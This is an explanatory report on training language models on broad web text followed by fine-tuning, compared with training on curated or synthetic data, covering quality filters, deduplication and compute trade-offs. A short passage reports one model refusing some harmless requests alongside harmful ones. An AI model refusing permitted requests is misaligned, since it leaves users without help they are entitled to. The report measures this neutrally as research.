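# Pre-training on everything and then fine-tuning for quality, compared with training only on curated data

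## The two ways of training and what a fair comparison holds equal

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns from an enormous quantity of writing, which developers can choose in two ways. They can train the model on as much varied text as they can get, most of it from the web, and then teach it to give good answers. Or they can train it only on selected, rewritten or purpose-written text from the start. The choice affects what a model knows, how often it gets facts wrong and how it responds to dangerous requests.

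### How a model learns from text

Both approaches train a model to predict the next token in a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The loss is the average penalty over text outside the training set, and lower is better.

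The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, gives an example of the sizes involved. Beam is an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters) with 501.3 billion parameters. It uses only 23.4 billion of them for any one token because it routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Pre-training, the first and longest stage, covered 23.8 trillion tokens. The training set held only 13.7 trillion unique tokens, so the model was trained for an average of 1.73 epochs, or complete passes through the set. Reflection deliberately varied this by type of data, with 2.3 epochs for computer code, 1.5 for English web pages and 0.7 for web pages in other languages, so the model never saw some of the pages in other languages.

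Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since web pages do both. Reflection then moved to midtraining, a late stage of pre-training that introduces better or more specialised text. Beam's midtraining used 850 billion tokens weighted toward science and code, then 100 billion to adapt the model to very long documents.

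Everything after that is post-training. It usually starts with fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. When no program can check an answer, developers can use preference training, in which the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between competing answers.

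### The two recipes

The broad recipe runs as follows.

1. Collect a pool of text: web crawls, code, books, scientific papers.
2. Remove duplicates and the worst pages, and decide how often to repeat the better sources.
3. Pre-train on what remains, usually with some midtraining at the end.
4. Fine-tune the base model on example answers.
5. Train it further on preferences or automatic scores.

The curated recipe puts most of the work before training begins.

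1. Decide what the model should know and be able to do.
2. Select documents that serve this purpose, have another language model rewrite them, or have it write new ones.
3. Train on that text alone from the first step, often for many epochs or in many reworded versions.
4. Add post-training if the text does not already contain enough questions and answers.

The two ways of training are the ends of a scale. Step 2 of the broad recipe already involves curation, and most models trained on curated data still go through step 4.

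### Where the recipes came from

The broad recipe took shape at OpenAI. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its developers did not fine-tune it. To get a translation, a user put a few sample translations in the prompt, and the model continued the pattern.

GPT-3, the best-known example of training on "everything", was trained on heavily filtered and weighted data. Its developers had found that lightly filtered versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, tended to be worse than more curated collections. So they kept only pages that resembled trusted reference texts, which cut 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, a little over 1% of the original. They also weighted the sources, so that Common Crawl supplied about 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of those used in training, while the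 model was trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over.

Predicting web text is a different goal from doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in three steps that remain the basis of post-training. First, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with good answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team adjusted the model by reinforcement learning, using the reward model to score its answers to 31,000 prompts. Raters preferred the smallest version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the full GPT-3.

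Training on curated data got its slogan from the title of a 2023 paper, *Textbooks Are All You Need*. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues trained a small code model, phi-1, on 6 billion tokens of "textbook quality" web text and 1 billion tokens of synthetic text (text that another language model wrote). They too fine-tuned their model afterwards.

*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, goes further toward the curated end. Its corpus, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers, expanded from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Its models get no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and instead learn from the corpus what post-training would normally teach. For example, a fifth of the questions about facts call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply, because a model trained only on confident answers would learn to always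 give one.

### Filtering and post-training together: Beam

Beam shows how a developer combines the two ideas today. Reflection began with 111 trillion tokens of English web text. Removing near-duplicates reduced this to 52.7 trillion. Simple rules about features such as document length reduced it to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers (small models that score documents) reduced it to 9.7 trillion, less than a tenth of the original crawl. The model still needed extensive post-training.

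Reflection likewise divided its safety work between pre-training and post-training. Before pre-training, it filtered out sexually explicit material and sensitive personal information. It plans to add filters for specific kinds of harm, but only for future training data, so Beam's handling of dangerous requests depends mainly on post-training. The company trained two models from the same midtrained checkpoint, one for coding and other long tasks and one for safety, accuracy and following instructions. It then trained the final Beam to reproduce the strengths of both.

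The safety lessons made up only 1.6% of the examples on which Reflection fine-tuned the second model, and 5% of the mix in its reinforcement learning. To write the safety examples, Reflection put its safety policy in a model's prompt and had the model draft several replies to each request. A judge model threw out drafts that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Reflection then deleted the policy from the prompts before training, so that Beam would have to apply the policy's principles without having them in the prompt.

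### What "better" can mean

Results on this subject often conflict because they measure different things. Loss is the smoothest measure and the easiest to compute, but it depends on the text. *It's All Training* warns against comparing losses across corpora, because a model that passes 17 times over the same 9 billion tokens of Wikipedia reaches a low loss on Wikipedia without necessarily doing well on anything else. Testing every model on the same outside text avoids this problem. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, average the loss over three collections, one each of general web pages, educational pages and synthetic text.

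Benchmark scores come closer to measuring what users want, but the same corpus can rank high or low depending on the benchmark. *CuraWeb* (2026) compares several filtered web corpora at 200 billion training tokens each. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu, which a classifier selected for educational value, scored 44.2% on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and 28.0% on MMLU, which covers dozens of school and university subjects. Both tests offer four choices per question, so guessing gives 25%.

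A fair comparison should separate factual accuracy from knowledge, because accuracy also depends on when a model chooses to answer. Reflection rewarded Beam with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering scores *p* points on average, which is higher than the score for declining only when *p* is above one half. The training taught Beam no new facts but changed when it answers. Before the training, when Beam reasoned for longer about questions it had declined after brief reasoning, it answered 41% of them wrongly; afterwards the share was 12%. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would miss most of this improvement in reliability.

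Measuring how well a model refuses harmful requests also requires two numbers, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests but be useless. On Reflection's own tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Many safety papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with.

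Good behaviour may also fail to last through later training. Compared with the fine-tuned version, the safety model after reinforcement learning refused harmful requests 8.3% more often in relative terms and complied with harmless ones 10.5% less often. Merging the two models then reduced refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and increased compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. These shifts happened within one company's planned pipeline, but once a model's parameters are public, other people can fine-tune it too. Even fine-tuning on harmless material such as school mathematics, which researchers call benign fine-tuning, can accidentally weaken safety training.

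### What a comparison has to hold equal

Training compute comes first, because almost any recipe improves with more of it. The standard estimate is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustment takes about four more. For a design like Beam's, only the active parameters count: 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, roughly ten times GPT-3's figure.

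A model with 1 billion parameters needs about 6 billion FLOP per training token, so a budget of 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP covers 100 billion tokens, whatever text they come from. That is half of an unfiltered pool of 200 billion tokens. In the samples that Mohri and colleagues filtered, a widely used set of rules, RefinedWeb, kept 13% of the tokens, and a much stricter procedure, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. At those rates, the same budget would cover the pool's filtered text about 4 times with RefinedWeb and about 24 times with DCLM-Baseline.

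| Training set | Unique tokens | Epochs at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Epochs at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 200 billion | 0.5 | 5 |
| RefinedWeb rules | 26 billion | 3.8 | 38 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 4.2 billion | 24 | 238 |

At the smaller budget, the model trains on half the pool once, so it makes sense to choose the better half. At the larger budget, the strict filter means the model trains on the same 4.2 billion tokens more than two hundred times. Repetition helps for a while, but earlier work that Mohri and colleagues cite found diminishing returns after about four epochs.

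The last column assumes that the extra compute goes into more tokens. If it goes into a model with 10 billion parameters instead, the number of epochs is the same as at the smaller budget. Model size can also determine whether filtering the same text helps or hurts. In experiments on a pool of 670 million tokens, Mohri and colleagues found that a model of 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered sets than on the unfiltered pool, however long they trained it. Models of 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the five filtered sets.

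This makes small experiments an unreliable guide to large models. A short test run on a big corpus uses only fresh text, even if the full-size run will repeat that corpus several times, so it makes strict filters look better than they would in the full-size run. Reflection dealt with this by shrinking the available data in proportion to the length of each test run, which kept the number of epochs roughly what it would be for Beam. The best cut-off still changed with model size. With English web text sorted into twenty quality tiers, the smallest test models did best on the top three and the largest on the top six. Reflection kept the top nine for Beam because its run was far longer than any test.

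Comparing two recipes at a single budget, even a carefully chosen one, also can't distinguish between two possible benefits of curation. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines advancement as improving the best result a model could reach with unlimited data, and acceleration as reaching the same result with less data. The difference appears at a larger budget, where the benefit of acceleration fades but that of advancement remains.

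They argue that improvement is possible only if the plain training text differs from the target (the text or tasks used to judge the model) and curation can reduce that difference. In one of their tests, the target and the plain training mix both weighted seven kinds of text equally. Five methods for optimising the mix reached average perplexities (the exponential of the loss) between 19.66 and 20.17, against 19.71 for the plain mix. With uncertainties of 0.12 to 0.17, even the best method made no measurable improvement. When the plain text did differ from the target, the gains persisted at the largest budgets they tried.

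They suggest training one plain model before curating any data and comparing its loss on the target with its loss on its own training text, after correcting for how hard each text is to predict. A clear difference indicates room for lasting improvement, although a difference near zero does not rule it out. Web pages differ plainly from the answers people want from an assistant, so on this account the argument between the two recipes is partly about when to narrow that gap. The curated recipe narrows it in the first stage of training, and the broad recipe leaves much of it to post-training.

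A fair comparison therefore also holds post-training equal. *It's All Training* compared models of about 600 million parameters that differed only in their pre-training text. One went through 9 billion tokens of Wikipedia about 17 times, and another went through 130 billion tokens of educational PDF documents about 1.2 times, so both used roughly the same compute. Before fine-tuning, neither could produce a valid answer to a multiple-choice question, so both would have looked worthless beside a model trained on SYNTH, whatever they had learned about the world. *It's All Training* fine-tuned both on conversations and exam questions, using about 0.2% more compute, before comparing scores. The SYNTH model still led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests.

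That test is much fairer but still uneven. The fine-tuning set held about 100 million tokens, while questions and answers appeared throughout the SYNTH model's training. The compute formula also leaves out the compute used to run the larger models that generated SYNTH. That compute is needed only once, and because PleIAs has released SYNTH publicly, other teams can train on it without generating it again.

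## How quality filters choose text from the web

Much of the text in a web crawl is poor training material, such as menus, advertisements, lists of keywords and copies of the same page. A filtering pipeline removes the worst of it in stages, usually running the fastest checks first so that the slower ones have less text to process.

### Extraction, rules and duplicates

Common Crawl publishes each page as both the original HTML and extracted plain text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) found in *The FineWeb Datasets* that the plain text kept too many menus and too much boilerplate, and that models did better when trained on text newly extracted from the HTML. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on text extracted in three ways and scored them on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. Training on Common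 Crawl's plain text gave a score of 20.7, while training on text from two better extractors gave 24.1 and 24.5.

Next, a small classifier estimates how likely a page is to be in English. Penedo and colleagues' FineWeb dataset keeps pages that score at least 0.65. Further rules filter out likely junk. One rejects pages in which too many lines, paragraphs or phrases repeat. Another requires at least two occurrences of common words such as "the", "of" and "with", which a bare list of product names would lack.

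Mohri and colleagues applied these three checks separately to a random sample of Common Crawl. The language check kept 28.2% of the tokens, the repetition rule 45.3% and the common-word rule 50.4%. If the checks were independent, only about 6% of the text would pass all three. But 13% passed these and several similar rules, so the checks often reject the same pages. For instance, a page in Turkish fails both the language check and the common-word rule.

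Developers used to write filtering rules after reading samples. Penedo and colleagues instead compared more than 50 statistics across a better and a worse version of the same crawl, looking for values that were more common in the worse one. They tested the 16 resulting candidate rules by training models on 28 billion tokens of filtered text, and kept three. One drops pages where 12% of lines or fewer end in punctuation, which removes about 10% of the tokens. An older rule, which dropped every line without final punctuation, had also raised models' scores but removed about 30%.

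Removing duplicates is harder than it sounds, because copies on the web often differ in a date or an advertisement. A common method, MinHash, compares documents by their short runs of words. Penedo and colleagues took every run of five words in a document and applied 112 hash functions, each of which reduces the whole set of runs to one number. For any one function, two documents get the same number with probability *s*, the share of their combined runs that appear in both. The team arranged the numbers in 14 groups of 8 and counted two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers matched in any group. The chance of that is

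1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴,

which is about 5% when *s* is one half, 77% at three quarters and over 99.9% at nine tenths.

Removing more duplicates did not always help. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls in their collection, which cut up to 90% of the oldest crawls but barely improved the trained models. They then trained one model on the 31 billion tokens that had survived from a 2013 crawl, and another on 171 billion tokens drawn from what they had removed from it. The model trained on the removed text was better. The surviving text had more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and bad formatting, probably because good pages stay online for years and so reappear in later crawls, while spam pages vanish. The team settled on removing duplicates within each crawl separately. In *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun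 and colleagues took a middle course for English. They used a corpus with duplicates removed across all crawls, then repeated documents more often if they had originally had many copies.

| Stage of the FineWeb pipeline | Tokens left | Share kept at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction, adult-site blocklist, language check, first rules | 36 trillion | not reported |
| Duplicates removed within each crawl | 20 trillion | 56% |
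| Further rules | 15 trillion | 75% |
| Classifier for educational value (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion | 9% |

### How a classifier ranks documents

Developers can detect broken pages with rules, but to detect shallow ones they have to train a classifier on examples. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and the University of Oxford, describes the usual procedure.

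1. Choose a reference set of "good" text, such as encyclopedia articles or clear answers to questions.
2. Convert each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its content.
3. Train a classifier to tell good documents from an equal number drawn at random from the pool.
4. Score the documents in the pool and keep the top fraction *k*.

Let p_good be the probability of drawing a given document from the good set, and p_pool the probability of drawing it from the pool. An ideal classifier gives the document the score

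score = p_good / (p_good + p_pool).

With *k* at 10%, the filter keeps the documents that score higher than 90% of the pool.

The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a document of a type that is common in the good set can still rank low. If the good set consists of answers to questions, it might include document A, which explains how to reset a password, and document B, which explains why ice floats. About 8 in every million documents are like A in both the good set and the pool, so A scores 8 / (8 + 8) = 0.5. Only 2 in every million good documents are like B, but just 0.5 in every million are in the pool, so B scores 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. Documents like A are four times as common in the good set as documents like B, but A ranks lower because its type is also common in the pool, and a cut-off of 0.6 would remove it.

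### What the filter selects

Many developers see this kind of filter as a way to get more text like the good set. Nait Saada and colleagues tested that idea on RedPajama-V2, a web collection of 32 trillion tokens. Their reference sets included OpenOrca (model-written answers), KnowledgePile (specialised knowledge) and ARC-Easy (a test of school science questions). For each reference set and several values of *k*, they trained a 350-million-parameter model on about 8 billion tokens, always with enough text to avoid repetition. Their other experiments used models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

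Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy. With a reference set of mathematical web pages, accuracy dipped at the strictest cuts, probably because the selected text was too specialised. Even as accuracy improved, the training text moved away from the reference text it was meant to resemble. For every reference set except ARC-Easy, loss on that set fell with mild filtering and rose again as the cut tightened. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, strict filtering could produce models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the whole pool.

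The formula explains how this can happen. Part of any good set is ordinary text, like document A, with many counterparts in the pool. Stricter filtering removes such text from the training set, so the model predicts it badly. To check this, the team divided KnowledgePile into ten parts by score. As filtering became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the top tenth and rose sharply on the bottom tenth. The filter therefore also selects within the good set, keeping the parts least like the pool, which tend to be better because the pool contains so much noise. Fine-tuning a model of 1.3 billion parameters on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved its ARC-Easy score, while fine-tuning on the same number of tokens from the whole set did not.

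Matching the good set more closely helped only when the model was tested on that same set. Nait Saada and colleagues tried importance sampling, which draws documents from the pool so that the selection as a whole resembles the good set. With OpenOrca as the good set, this lowered the loss on OpenOrca but gave worse benchmark scores than the classifier did.

The team then tested whether filtered web text could train a better model than the good set itself. For a fair test they needed a good set large enough to train on without repetition, so they built one from the 20% of the pool that scored highest against OpenOrca. They used this set as the reference for a second round of filtering and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the larger good set reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the top 1% reached 53.8%.

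The good set that performed worse in that test was itself loosely filtered web text, so the result provides little evidence about books, expert writing or purpose-written textbooks. The test also favored a 1% cut over a 20% cut, since stricter filtering with OpenOrca had already raised accuracy in the first experiment. KnowledgePile provides stronger evidence that a respected collection may contain a lot of text that does little for benchmark scores.

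Nait Saada and colleagues also questioned whether the classifier's score measures quality. They proposed that if one set of text is better than another, a model trained on the better set should predict even the worse set more accurately than a model trained on the worse set. Scrambled text mostly passed this test, since training on less scrambled documents improved predictions of more scrambled ones. Text ranked by a classifier failed it, because models trained on middle-ranking documents predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% better than models trained on those parts. They conclude that the score mainly reflects similarity to benchmarks in style and subject. They recommend using filters to remove bad text on a large scale, and using small good sets to guide the filters instead of training on them directly.

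### How much filters improve a model

Filtering shows the clearest gains in training runs short enough to use mostly unrepeated text. Li and colleagues began with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and compared several filters using the same models and training budgets. A model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 27.5 on the 22 tasks when trained on text filtered only by rules and deduplication. Choosing pages by how other pages link to them lowered the score to 26.1, while having a language model judge whether each page was helpful raised it to 28.6. A simple classifier based on words and pairs of words did best, at 30.2.

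The choice of reference set made a larger difference. The best one combined model-written instructions and answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. With it, a model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 41.0, compared with 37.5 for a mix like the one behind GPT-3's filter and 35.7 for Wikipedia. Keeping the top 10% of documents worked better than keeping 15% or 20%, which led to scores of 39.8 and 38.7.

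The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, holds 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6% of the pool. The same procedure kept a little more of the text in Mohri and colleagues' samples (2.1%), perhaps because a small sample contains fewer duplicates. A model of about 7 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from DCLM-Baseline, scored 64% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute.

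Li and colleagues also tested the common practice of adding hand-picked sources to web text. In their test, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and a question-and-answer site made up a third of the mix. This raised scores by 1.4 to 2.2 points for three less thoroughly filtered web datasets but lowered them by 1.2 points for DCLM-Baseline. However, the tests mostly measured language understanding, and the team still added code and mathematics when training their final model.

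Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu with a classifier that rates pages directly instead of comparing them with a pool. They had Llama 3 70B, a large language model, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value at school level, then trained a much smaller model to predict these scores. They kept the FineWeb pages with a predicted score of 3 or more. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, which adds harder science questions to those in ARC-Easy. A model of the same size trained on the same number of tokens from FineWeb scored 33% and 46%.

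A more recent test from Google found smaller and less even gains. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, grouped similar passages into a tree of clusters and had a language model rate about 100 passages from each cluster. They kept clusters with clearly high average ratings, discarded those with clearly low ones, and repeated the process on the smaller clusters inside the rest. The language model rated fewer than 10% of the passages. The team trained models of 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each, and compared them with models trained on random samples from the same three web datasets. Filtering by clusters improved average scores across eight benchmarks by 1% to 5% in relative terms.

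The scores for the largest model on text from FineWeb, in percent, show where the gains came from.

| Benchmark | Random sample | FineWeb-Edu classifier | Clusters rated for general quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 37.9 | 48.5 | 45.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 22.2 | 27.5 | 25.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible next sentence) | 71.1 | 68.6 | 72.5 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 63.1 | 60.6 | 63.5 |
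| MMLU | 25.4 | 26.0 | 25.7 |
| Average of all eight | 48.8 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

The educational classifier greatly improved scores on science questions but lowered them on everyday language. All three models scored close to chance on MMLU. The random sample came from text that had already been through FineWeb's rules and deduplication, so the table shows only the effect of the last stage. It doesn't establish which of the two filters is better, because their ratings came from different language models.

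A single quality score also misses pages that are useful in ways it does not measure. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, looked for such pages in a private Amazon web collection that three classifiers had sorted into 200 levels of quality. Production training draws mainly on the top level. The team searched the next nine, using labels for properties such as depth of reasoning and how long the information stays valid ("timeliness"). Their best filter required a minimum educational level, some depth of reasoning and content that does not go out of date, and it kept 10.3% of the text.

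In training runs of up to 56.6 billion tokens, models trained on this recovered text did better on mathematics and programming than those trained on the unfiltered top level. Their loss on correct answers was 10.9% lower for a set of difficult mathematics problems and 13.7% lower for two programming tests, but about 4% higher on MMLU. Lower loss does not always mean more correct answers. The team had also chosen the filter by its results on the same tests, so these figures probably overstate its benefit. Filtering for timeliness improved the top level too, so the lower levels are not necessarily the better source. Still, text that the same filter recovered from levels 150 to 190 gave better programming results than the unfiltered top level. Developers often discard text of that quality, and those levels hold about five times as many tokens as the nine above them.

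### How filters go wrong

A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the good set from the pool, including features unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that a classifier trained on them gave higher scores to short documents. The bias disappeared only when they used similarly short documents from the pool for comparison.

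Quality classifiers can also reward style rather than content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents to read like Wikipedia articles while keeping the same information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 out of 5. Across three classifiers, the new style alone moved about 5% to 7% of documents past the usual cut-off of 3. Part of the problem is in the ratings the classifiers learn from. When students rated 100 pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a language model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap may be smaller.

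Filters also change which subjects and kinds of writing a model learns. FineWeb-Edu has proportionally more text about education, history and politics than FineWeb, and less about business, law, entertainment and travel. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, but worse at predicting general web pages, Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. A filter for lasting information tends to remove news and editorials, which made up 89% of the most time-sensitive category in the text that Varshney and colleagues labelled. Developers built the best-known classifiers for English, and other languages have had less attention, although *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes later work that trained separate classifiers for 20 languages.

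Benchmarks can hide these losses, because filters tend to favour text that resembles the benchmarks. Godey and colleagues filtered for accurate, clear and well-organised writing instead of educational value, and trained models of 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. Their models scored below most others of similar size on benchmarks. But a language model used to judge writing samples tended to rate theirs above those of the other models, in both French and English.

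They also found that quality classifiers give very high scores to leaked benchmark questions, so a strict filter can increase the share of test material in the training data. Li and colleagues had checked whether leaks affected DCLM-Baseline's results by deleting passages that matched questions from MMLU and HellaSwag, then training again. Scores did not fall (MMLU went from 51.8% to 52.7%), so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the dataset's gains on those two tests.

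Very strict filtering can lower even benchmark scores. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) was an early report of this effect. Gao used a classifier like GPT-3's to prepare training sets of 40 gigabytes each, with the loosest filter discarding 41% of documents and the strictest 93%, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. Because the sets were equal in size, a shortage of text can't explain the decline.

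Gao attributed the drop in model performance after aggressive filtering to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. The filter's reference set consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, so a strict filter selected text that resembled those pages, whether or not it was good. The share of book-like text held steady until the filter discarded about 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier.

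The results of Li and colleagues fit this explanation. When they used the same kind of Reddit-linked pages as the reference and kept the top 10%, their model scored 34.7, below the 36.9 they got from RefinedWeb, which uses only rules and deduplication. When they kept the top 10% using their own reference set, the model scored 41.0. How much text a developer can safely remove therefore depends on the reference set as well as the compute budget.

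## How much web text to remove for a given computing budget

A larger computing budget lets a developer train on more tokens, but a stricter filter leaves fewer tokens to use. With a large enough budget, the developer runs out of filtered text and must either repeat it or add text that the filter rejected. The best cut-off therefore depends on how quickly repeated text loses its value and how much the rejected text helps or harms.

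### When the good text runs out

The Chinchilla rule, a common guide to splitting compute between model size and training length, is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore need about 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline holds only 3.8 trillion tokens, so the model would have to go through it more than five times.

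The limit of about four epochs comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. The study compared repeated text with fresh text at a fixed compute budget (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, 2025).

Five epochs is only a little past that limit. But many developers now train for much longer than the Chinchilla rule suggests, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. Mohri and colleagues use a ratio of 600 tokens per parameter, which they take from DeepSeek V4. At that ratio, a trillion-parameter model needs 600 trillion tokens, which is 158 epochs of DCLM-Baseline or 2.5 epochs of the 240 trillion tokens it was selected from.

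DCLM-Baseline also has less variety than its size suggests. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a version built from a small part of Common Crawl and 83% of one built from 20 times as much. Quality filters tend to favour pages with many copies, so near-duplicates make up a larger share of strictly filtered text than of text that has only passed RefinedWeb's rules.

### Repeating good text or adding worse text

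Early evidence that the best filter depends on compute came from models that learn to match images with captions. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) tested a popular filter on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs, keeping the 10% whose captions best fitted their images. After training on 128 million samples, or about ten epochs of the filtered set, average accuracy on 18 tasks was 7.5% higher with the filter than without it. Past 450 million samples, when the model trained on the filtered set had seen each pair about 35 times, the unfiltered pool gave better results.

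They explain the reversal with a half-life. In their formula, the error falls as a power of the number of samples, and the exponent halves for every τ times the model has already seen a sample. A strictly filtered pool starts with a better exponent, but its samples repeat sooner, so the exponent also shrinks sooner. When they varied the cut-off of a similar filter, keeping the top 10% to 20% worked best at 32 million samples, and the loosest setting, 40%, worked best at 640 million. The epoch counts don't carry over to language models, because these image models learn by comparing samples with one another, so a repeated image is still compared with new samples.

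Fang and colleagues tested the same trade-off on text. They compared DCLM-Baseline, which is strictly filtered, with the set it was selected from, which is ten times larger and filtered only with RefinedWeb's rules. Each model trained on the same total number of tokens, either one epoch of the larger set or up to ten epochs of a proportionally smaller amount of DCLM-Baseline. Even at ten epochs, DCLM-Baseline gave better average scores on 22 tasks at several compute budgets.

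This result depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls every parameter slightly toward zero during training to discourage memorisation. With the usual setting, a model of 12.6 billion parameters scored 0.550 after one epoch of DCLM-Baseline and 0.489 after ten epochs of a tenth as much text. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-epoch score to 0.523, reversing more than half of the drop from repetition. The team suggests increasing weight decay roughly with the square root of the number of epochs.

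When models were trained on fewer tokens per parameter, the strictly filtered set, DCLM-Baseline, could be repeated fewer times before the larger set gave better results. The larger set never had to be repeated in this comparison. Fang and colleagues expect that once text is much scarcer than compute, repeating the larger set a couple of times will work better than repeating the smaller one many times.

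A developer can also repeat the best documents more often than the rest. In one test, Fang and colleagues built training sets of 138 billion tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters, drawing on 280 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline that included duplicates. The model scored 34.1 when they left the duplicates as they were, and 40.4 when they removed them and repeated the best documents about three times each. It scored 41.2 when they made more copies of documents with higher quality scores, up to five copies each.

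### Training on the whole crawl

Mohri and colleagues instead asked how good a model a pool of text can produce with unlimited compute. For each dataset, they varied the model's size and the number of training steps and recorded the lowest loss they could reach. Since nobody can train for many epochs on all of Common Crawl, they drew a random sample of 670 million tokens and filtered it in five ways.

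| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| Common-word rule | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition rule | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

As compute increased, the unfiltered pool went from the worst choice to the best. It eventually beat all five filters for models with 330 million parameters or more, and did so sooner for larger models. There was no sign of this with 15 million parameters, even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 epochs of the pool. A model with 1 billion parameters reached the lowest loss, 3.37, on the unfiltered pool, and losses were still falling with model size.

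The team then added junk to the pool to find out how much bad text a model can take. Some of the junk was documents strung together from 10,000 made-up "words" of three to eight random letters. The rest was new web pages with their words in random order. At most, there was eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text.

Both kinds of junk, shuffled pages and random strings, did lasting harm to the 15-million-parameter model. Larger models caught up, and shuffled pages even helped them. At 330 million parameters, models trained with shuffled text overtook the model trained on the pool alone after about 11 billion training tokens. The only exception was the model with eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, which had not overtaken it but was still improving when training stopped at 100 billion tokens. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" near "France", so a model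 can learn from it which words belong together. Random strings mostly neither helped the larger models nor did them lasting harm.

The shuffled text did have one drawback. At the start of a document, nothing indicates yet whether the words will be in order. When Mohri and colleagues measured the loss on first tokens alone, the models trained with shuffled text no longer had an advantage.

### From a small sample to the whole web

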